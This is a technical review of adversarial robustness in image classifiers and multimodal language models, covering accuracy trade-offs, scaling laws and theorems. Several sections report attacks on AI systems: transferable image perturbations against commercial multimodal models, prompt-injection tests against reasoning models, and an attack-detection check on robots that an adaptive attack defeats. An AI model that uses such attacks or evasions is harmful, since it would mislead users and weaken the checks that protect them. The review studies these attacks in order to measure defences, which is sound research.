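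There is also evidence that adversarially trained networks drop weak features altogether. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a finding that these networks tend to use only features strongly correlated with the label. Elimadi's toy networks also dropped their weak features, which reduced superposition, but the set-up nearly guaranteed that result.

On photographs, the network probably both cleans up its neurons and drops fragile features. Cleaning up neurons alone should hardly lower its clean accuracy, yet that accuracy falls. More data and a larger network recover a good deal of the loss, which they should not do if the network only dropped fragile features. Mean clean accuracy among the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Better architectures also contributed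 to this rise, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss was avoidable.

### The price on the leaderboard

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The newest model on the leaderboard at that time dated from 2024. For each ranking, the table gives the most robust model, the most accurate ordinary model, and the average accuracy that all the robust models lose compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

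| Dataset and budget | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust | Best ordinary model, clean | Average loss, similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

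Adversarial training greatly improves robust accuracy, which is close to zero for an ordinary network at these budgets. But it lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 99.50% to 93.6%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors on them. It also still gets a quarter of the images wrong under attack.

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since that model may also have a better architecture or more training data. The last column gives a fairer comparison, but about half of its matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. On CIFAR-100, the average loss falls to 13.96 points for the ten models with an exact match. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the ordinary networks were often trained with an older recipe, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

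All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes the features of an already trained network sparser. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. If the two networks are otherwise comparable, MeanSparse added about 1.6 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Sparsification can also hide gradients from attacks, so I would want to see results from adaptive attacks before treating the whole gain as real.

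*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a plug-in based on a similar idea raised an adversarially trained 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is the highest in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, but still 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model.

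### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to produce up to 100 million synthetic ones per generator. They measured the quality of these images by FID, a statistical distance from real images that is zero for a perfect generator. From hundreds of training runs, they fitted the loss under attack as

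L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. With perfect synthetic images, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. Otherwise B is 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E is 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With their best generator's FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. The predicted robust accuracy is 73.6%, and the network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. The prediction is for a slightly weaker attack, which tends to give figures about a point higher. Doubling both the network and the data would take four times the computation and add only about 1.5 points.

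Scaling does not remove the last term, which limits robust accuracy to about 90% with perfect synthetic images and about 84% with images at an FID of 1.65. Better generators would therefore matter more than larger networks in the long run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

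The law is well supported within the tested range, and it also predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images left out of the fit. The ceiling is much less certain because it depends on extending the curve to hundreds of millions of times more computation. A different formula that fitted the same experiments gives an E of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both figures apply to one family of networks and one training method, so a method that used features differently could have another ceiling.

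A network trained on 300 million synthetic images and no real photographs reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, beating the previous record. The scaling law also showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. Using the same amount of computation as one earlier leader, a network less than a third its size was about one percentage point more robust.

### When people are fooled too

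Part of the ceiling may come from the attacks themselves. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to label those attacked images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would label all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

That is close to the predicted ceiling of 90%, but the agreement may be partly luck. The human figure comes from three people and is an upper estimate, since they might have missed some of the other 7,371 images. They did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions, so they mislabelled roughly a tenth of those. About a third of the human error therefore comes from photographs that are hard to recognise even without an attack.

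Bartoldson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label the attacked images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

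These cases are good evidence that a strongly robust network uses some of the same features as people, because attacks that fooled the network also changed what people saw. They also support Fort's claim that some successful attacks at 8/255 change what the picture shows. But 1,902 of the network's errors were on valid images, so most of its errors are still mistakes by human standards.

The 90% is not a fixed human limit either, because the attacks targeted the network, not people. In other experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite, images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more often than those made by attacking ordinary networks. The share of invalid images may therefore grow as networks improve.

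The attacks used in adversarial training can also produce invalid images. In one example, an attack made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. Training then teaches the network to call this image a horse, which could account for some of the lost accuracy on clean images. Removing such images from training would test this.

### Attacks outside the training budget

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reported that adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. In an extreme case from Schott and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a network that did well against L-infinity attacks at the budget used in its training failed completely against changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network in the diffusion classifier tests was about 18 points less robust at an L2 budget of 0.5 than the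 current leader for that budget. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the mismatch between training and attack explains only part of that gap.

Protection doesn't always extend to damage that nobody designed, either, as the tests of the simulated visual cortex found with noisy and blurred photographs.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest a possible reason. A network only needs to remove as much of the dense mixture as the training attack exploits, so training on a weak attack can leave much of it in place. Similarly, training on a strong attack within one budget may leave weaknesses that only matter under a different norm. Training on several kinds of attack would expose more of these weaknesses, but the designer still has to choose the kinds in advance.

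## Large multimodal models and reasoning before the answer

The defences so far were all designed to make a network robust. Meanwhile, AI companies have built far more capable systems, mostly for other purposes, and these might have learned to use features more insightfully. Multimodal large language models (MLLMs), such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about images. Typically, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these numbers and the text of the question to write the answer.

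Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to suit the kind of check Jetley and colleagues had in mind. A model could mention the diamond stripes, then the antlers and legs, and conclude that the photograph shows a deer.

### How often leading models misdescribe a perturbed photograph

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that three commercial models, given a slightly altered photograph of a pizza, all described elephants and their natural environment. The attack was developed on other networks and transferred to these models.

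Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how often this happens. They used open vision encoders to make the perturbations and tested each commercial model on 1,000 photographs. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Each model captioned the altered photograph and an unaltered photograph of the attacker's target subject. GPT-4o then scored how similar the two captions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack. The table also gives results for an earlier attack, M-Attack-v2. The tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash date from August 2026.

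| Model | Success of the earlier attack | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

These models are not robust at this budget, and an attacker with access to their gradients would probably do better still. But subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give robust accuracy, because a model that called the pizza a hat would count as having resisted the attack, while one that mentioned both pizza and elephants might count as fooled.

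Newer models do a little better in two of the three families, but the attack matters more than the model version. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) reported 44.5% for its own best attack on GPT-5.4. The later attack reached 67.2% on the same model. Scoring is unlikely to explain the difference, because M-Attack-v2 got almost the same result in both papers (37.9% and 38.3%).

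Other comparisons between model versions are mixed too. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether an image matched a text, and found the GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

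### Size alone

Companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the evidence on whether size helps comes from open ones. In the two open families tested, it made little difference. Jia and colleagues misled Qwen2.5-VL on 82.1% of photographs with 7 billion weights and on 82.3% with 72 billion. Yuan and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-VL succeeded 80.6% of the time with 8 billion weights and 77.6% with 32 billion.

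This is probably because most of the extra weights go into the language model rather than the vision encoder. Robustness can differ much more between model families. Yuan and colleagues succeeded on 28.0% of photographs with Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights, but on 57.3% with the smaller Llama 3.2, which has 11 billion. Scaling up adversarial training does make image classifiers more robust, so these results are evidence only that size by itself doesn't.

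### Reasoning about text with a right answer

Reasoning looked more promising in early 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the inference-time compute, which is the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. They did no adversarial training for these tasks.

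In the mathematical tasks, the model had to add or multiply two numbers or solve a harder problem. The attacker controlled a marked-off passage in the prompt, which the model was told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model give the correct answer plus one, seven times the correct answer, or 42. For one common kind of attack, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, regardless of the attacker's effort. The success rate also fell to zero in most settings when the model had to answer a factual question from a web page containing hostile instructions.

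There were several exceptions:

- With very little reasoning, some attacks failed because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. A little more reasoning then made it easier to fool.
- An attacker with full access to the model could still succeed often, although more reasoning usually helped there too.
- Reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous and the attacker could look for loopholes.
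- Some attacks made the model reason less. At most settings, the model was also easier to fool in the 5% of cases where it reasoned longest, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models, using only text. In one test, the prompt explicitly told the model to follow a main instruction and ignore a stray one in the accompanying data. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the stray instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 75% with a budget of 16,000.

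The benefit disappeared when Wu and colleagues also counted what the model wrote while reasoning. By that measure, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% to under 20%. Their explanation is simple. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This matters if the reasoning contains a secret, or if the model can take actions before it finishes reasoning. It matters much less for labelling images, where a wrong guess during the reasoning does no harm if the final answer corrects it.

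### Reasoning about perturbed images

Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed, within a budget of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning raised accuracy slightly. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the attacks fooled o1-v on 46% of the images at first and on 39% with the most reasoning tested, a difference of about 14 photographs. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with attacks.

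In tests by Yuan and colleagues, turning reasoning on hardly changed how often their attack succeeded. The success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% of photographs for GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. With 1,000 photographs, differences this small could be due to chance. But a request for a caption gives a model little reason to look for contradictions, so reasoning might have a larger effect on a question that calls for careful checking.

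Similar results have appeared in models that control robots. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared a model without reasoning, one that reasons in text and one that reasons internally. Changing the amount of reasoning barely affected how fragile the models were.

### What reasoning can and cannot recover

Reasoning helps much more with arithmetic than with perturbed photographs because the attacker in the mathematical tasks could add misleading text but couldn't change the problem. One of the problems was 66 × 53, and a model can work out that the answer is 3,498 no matter how persuasive the case for 42 is. In a perturbed photograph, the attacker has altered the evidence that the model has to reason from.

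In the usual design, the language model gets all its information about an image from the vision encoder's output. If a perturbed photograph of a pizza and a real photograph of elephants produced exactly the same output, the model would be just as likely to say "elephants" for both, however long it reasoned. Engstrom and colleagues found that an attacker can make an ordinary image classifier represent two very different images in nearly the same way.

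Most attacks probably leave some of the original evidence intact. Suppose the encoder passes on ten equally informative cues and the attack changes three of them from "pizza" to "elephant". By reasoning carefully, a model can detect the conflict and answer "pizza", which the other seven cues still support. If the attack changes nine, careful reasoning will lead to "elephant". A model that can crop the image and encode it again could gather new evidence, but an attacker who knew this could try to make the attack work on the crops as well.

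McDonald and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model that has only corrupted evidence. They had other models describe attacked photographs, then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the descriptions. LLaVA-v1.5, which has an ordinary vision encoder, described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Across the dataset, more reasoning did not make Claude more accurate on LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions. A model trained heavily on attacked images described the coot as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more. A short description loses much more information than an encoder's output does, so this test is an extreme version of the problem.

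### Making the encoder robust first

They then used Attack-Bard to compare models with and without adversarial training, asking each to choose a label both directly and after reasoning. The last column divides accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. In each cell, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images | Share of clean accuracy kept |
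|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% | 55%, 54% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, encoder only | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% | 91%, 92% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% | 100%, 101% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion weights | None | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% | 43%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | None | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% | 23%, 27% |

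The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so the two groups' accuracies aren't directly comparable. The images were made to fool other models, so even the 73.0% is not a robust accuracy in the strict sense.

Judging by the last column, reasoning made most of the models better at recognising objects but hardly changed how much of that ability they kept under attack. Adversarial training made a far larger difference. Even without reasoning, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 beat LLaVA-v1.5 with reasoning by 11.5 points on attacked images, although its clean accuracy was lower. McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, since only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly on attacked images. That somewhat overstates the contrast, because their threshold for significance was strict and LLaVA-v1.5 got 13 more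 attacked images right with reasoning, compared with 19 more for FARE-LLaVA-v1.5.

An experiment with longer reasoning fits either interpretation. On attacked images, a version of InternVL 3.5 with a 20-billion-weight language model gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning, but the reasoning helped significantly after light adversarial training of the vision encoder. For an attacked photograph of a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the robust version's reasoning. It came up four times in the original version's reasoning, which included a claim that the snout was absent and led to a wrong answer. Some versions that had lost more accuracy on unattacked images in exchange for robustness gained little from extra reasoning, so a more robust encoder doesn't always make reasoning more useful.

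They also ran white-box attacks, but in those "more compute" meant repeating a sentence in the prompt that stated the correct answer, such as that the ball in the picture was round. The repetition made the most robust model much harder to fool but barely helped LLaVA-v1.5. This tests whether a model can still follow written instructions when an image is under attack, rather than whether it can work out the answer by reasoning.

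An attacker may be able to hide a conflict in the evidence. Trinh and colleagues tried to detect attacks on robots by checking whether a model's actions matched its stated plan. The check looked almost perfect in ordinary tests but did no better than chance against an adaptive attack.

### Evidence that the language model matters too

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an attack succeeds depends more on the language model than on the encoder. They perturbed 200 photographs to make the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL answer "A coconut", and the attack worked on 38 of them. At several points inside the model, they ranked every token in its vocabulary by how strongly the activations favoured it, and checked how far the attack had moved "coconut" up the list.

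Where the image enters the language model, "coconut" ranked an average of 5,724 places higher than normal for the photographs that fooled the model and 3,619 places higher for a sample of those that did not. By the last layer, it was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the first group, but 1,580 places lower than normal for the second. The language model had apparently suppressed the false signal in the second group.

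This would count against the view that a corrupted encoder output determines the model's answer, and it would fit the idea that later layers can check one piece of evidence against another. But the two groups of photographs already differed at the encoder's output, and the researchers had sorted them partly by how well an attack on the encoder alone worked. The encoder may have preserved more of the original evidence from the resistant photographs.

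Another of their measurements looks wrong. Once the model had written "A", the word "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among candidates for the next word for all 200 photographs, attacked or not. They call this a constant of the architecture, but a model could hardly describe photographs if its next word did not depend on the image. The results are also correlational and come from one model and one target caption. A better test would be to copy activations from a resistant photograph into the model while it processes a vulnerable one, one layer at a time, and see which layers restore the correct description.

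## Proved limits on accuracy, data, size and computation

No method described so far produces a network that is both as accurate as an ordinary one and robust at the usual perturbation budgets. Several theorems suggest why this is hard. Each holds only for certain data or networks, so we need to check whether its assumptions fit photographs and whether a cleverer use of features could avoid the limit it proves.

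### When an attacked input looks like a real one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In the proof's example, each input is a list of numbers, called features, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is weaker and equals ηy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

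When d = 3,072 and η = 2/√d, or about 0.036, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.4% of the time. But the average of all the weak features is centred two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose an attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, or 0.072, towards the wrong class. This shift is tiny compared with the noise in each feature, but it leaves the average centred two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so its sign is right only 2.3% of the time.

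A classifier could rely on the first feature instead. If p is 0.95, it gets 95% right with or without an attack, because only a change of 1 or more could reverse that feature. Combining all the features in the most accurate way raises accuracy on clean inputs to 99.2%, but lowers accuracy under this attack to 9.8%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an L-infinity budget of 2η or more is at most

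p/(1 − p) × δ.

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof works because the attacked inputs look like real data. In 5% of clean inputs, the first feature points to the wrong class while the weak features tend to point to the right one. When the attacker shifts the weak features of the other 95%, those inputs become indistinguishable from the rare 5% but have the opposite label. A classifier that gets the rare inputs right must therefore get the attacked ones wrong. If it errs on 1% of all clean inputs, it errs on at most a fifth of the rare ones, so it correctly classifies at most about a fifth of the attacked 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

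No choice of features, amount of data or size of network can avoid this trade-off, because the attacked input no longer contains the evidence needed to classify it. However, if a person can still label an attacked photograph correctly, the evidence must still be in it. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. The trade-off could therefore still apply to the last few points of accuracy, which may depend on those features.

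Two recent theorems extend the trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify points from bell-shaped clouds. Adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in the simplest case, where there is no loss. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies limited data and proves that, for a certain range of attack budgets, no method can make both its worst-case clean error and its error under attack fall as fast as possible as data grows.

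### Classes that lie far apart

In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the same is true of real images by measuring the smallest L-infinity distance between any two images with different labels.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
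|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A handful of duplicates and very noisy images were first removed from the last two datasets. In every case the distance is more than twice the budget, so an image altered within that budget is always closer to its original than to any image of another class in the dataset.

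If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues proved this by constructing one, which picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An unaltered frog image is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 2r from every other class. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from the frog class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same. The ten-cluster data on which separate features gave robustness are also separated in this way, apart from the noise.

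They concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they measured only a sample of images, and closer pairs may exist that are too rare to appear in it. But overlap between the classes is unlikely to explain why networks lose so much accuracy at these budgets.

This classifier needs to know every possible frog, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of frogs. Suppose a new photograph of a frog is 0.4 from the nearest training frog and 0.3 from the nearest training truck. The classes are still well separated, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image will label the frog a truck. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this a misalignment problem. The ideal diffusion classifier avoided it only because its designers had also fitted it to the test images.

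Adversarially trained networks have a similar problem. In tests by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, one such network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The network could evidently fit its training images robustly, but it didn't learn a rule that worked as well on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised one TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. These figures come from a ten-step gradient attack, so stronger attacks would probably lower them.

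A more recent theorem is also encouraging in principle. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of a robust classifier with that of the most accurate one. If the classifier can take a sufficiently wide range of forms, the distance between the boundaries is at most proportional to the budget ε, or to √ε when the most accurate boundary is less regular. Earlier results about the conflict between accuracy and robustness often assumed simple classifiers. But a small distance between the boundaries does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because many images may lie between them.

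### How many examples robustness needs

A classifier may need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two noisy clouds of points, centred at θ and −θ.

For example, suppose θ has 3,072 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4. One labelled example is enough to build an accurate classifier. We multiply its coordinates by its label and use the results as the weights of a linear score. For a new point from the positive class, the score averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 940, so it is negative, and the classifier wrong, for roughly one point in 2,000.

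Most of each weight is noise, however, and an attacker can exploit all of it. The magnitudes of the weights add up to about 10,100. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by half of that, about 5,050, which cuts accuracy to around 2%. If we average 16 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to a quarter. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 1,800, and accuracy stays above 99%.

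Schmidt and colleagues proved that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. When the noise is about as strong as a one-example classifier can tolerate, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every learning method, however much computation it uses. The learner can estimate θ only from the training examples, and an attacker who subtracts that estimate from an input can make the two classes look alike to the learner.

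Their other model shows that the need for more data can depend on how a classifier uses its features. Every coordinate is now either +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But first rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. This improvement comes from responding differently to the same features, which is what Jetley and colleagues hoped for.

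Rounding also worked in experiments on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. A layer that applied thresholds to the pixels made networks almost as robust as the best known ones at a budget of 0.1. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most colour values lie in between.

Robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that when a linear classifier could separate the classes robustly, the number of examples needed to learn such a classifier grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number needed for ordinary learning on the same data does not depend on the number of dimensions. This result covers only linear classifiers, but for photographs, adversarial training improves when given millions of synthetic images,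 which suggests that lack of data is a large part of the problem.

### A robust classifier that training cannot find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) showed that finding a robust classifier can take too long even with enough data. It first proved that, for a broad set of tasks, data are not the main obstacle. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, the number of examples needed to find one nearly as good grows with the logarithm of N, so squaring N only doubles the number of examples. But the method in the proof compares all the candidates, and there may be exponentially many.

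They then constructed a task that is easy to learn when nobody attacks, and for which a moderate number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier. They proved that no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through averages can learn to be robust on this task. Gradient descent and most other common training methods use data this way.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) gave a simpler construction in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a generator that depends on the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart quickly, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing without them.

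The classes are nonetheless far apart. Suppose a generator expands seeds of 500 bits into strings of 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and fewer than one random string in a billion is within 100 flipped bits of any of them. A classifier that recognised everything within 50 flips of a generated string would therefore be accurate and would withstand up to 50 flips by an attacker. (The proof establishes robustness by this kind of counting, and speed by a theorem about unaltered strings, so it is less clear that one fast classifier achieves both.)

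The proof makes ordinary learning easy by adding one extra number to each input. This number is an extreme non-robust feature: it reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can reverse it. A network can immediately reach high clean accuracy by using it, but no efficient training method can find a robust classifier, even though one exists.

A better use of features would solve this task, but those features can't be learned from the examples in any reasonable time. Knowledge from outside the data, such as the two primes, removes the difficulty. Researchers have tried to supply such knowledge for photographs with labelled parts and recordings from the visual cortex, but these have helped only modestly so far. There is no evidence that the classes of photographs are hidden the way a message is in a cipher, and people learn to recognise objects quite robustly. The theorems show that computation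 can be an obstacle, but they don't establish that it is one for image classifiers.

### Larger networks for smoother functions

A network may also be too small to be robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a function's output per unit of L2 change in its input. A function with a small L cannot change from one label to another over a short distance in its input.

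They proved that if a function with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions closely enough, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The argument relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the labels are random, the probability that a particular function with constant L fits all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited size can represent only about exp(p) distinguishably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. So p must be at least about nd/L² for there to be a decent chance that at least one of these functions fits the labels.

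CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If images are scaled to a length of about 1, the formula gives an L of at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 10 for one with 1.5 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

These figures show how the bound scales, but they aren't guarantees. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to several more kinds of data and to functions with more than one output, and derives explicit constants. With those constants, each figure is more than 500 times smaller, so the 55 becomes about 0.1, which rules out almost nothing.

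Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the law with real networks, while stressing that the comparison was highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with an "effective dimension", because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixels could. For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust network would need between 10 and 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time had. But they also cited an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40. With 14 million images, a robust network would then need only about 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had.

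The law applies only when the labels contain some noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow. Stopping training before that point can avoid the bound. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) keeps the noise but drops two other assumptions, isoperimetry and the requirement that the function change only gradually as its parameters change. The resulting bound for general data is weaker. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), it grows as n^(1/d), which for CIFAR-10 is 1.004 before constants. Most of the law's strength therefore comes from isoperimetry.

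Other theorems extend the law in ways that matter more for classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classification, in which a network again needs about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable decisions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) settles a case that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. They had already shown that the law can fail for three-layer networks unless the weights are limited in size.

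Because the law covers almost any kind of network, arranging the features differently cannot make a network of fixed size more robust than the law allows. This is consistent with the superposition account, in which robustness requires extra capacity. But under the law, size is only a necessary condition, and large networks trained in the ordinary way are still easy to fool.

### Ignoring changes that matter

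A network should not keep the same label under every change within the budget if some of those changes alter what the picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies changes that make people choose a new label while the network keeps the old one, such as turning a 3 into a 5 with a few strokes. A network that ignores such a change is excessively invariant.

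A fixed budget causes this because distance in pixel values doesn't match how different two images look to people. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length was barely visible. A network that keeps its label under every change of length 19 must give the pineapple photograph the same label as the goldfinch. A smaller budget allows the network to label them differently, but no longer protects it against larger changes that people would ignore.

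A better measure of distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as the original task. The measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a measure could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

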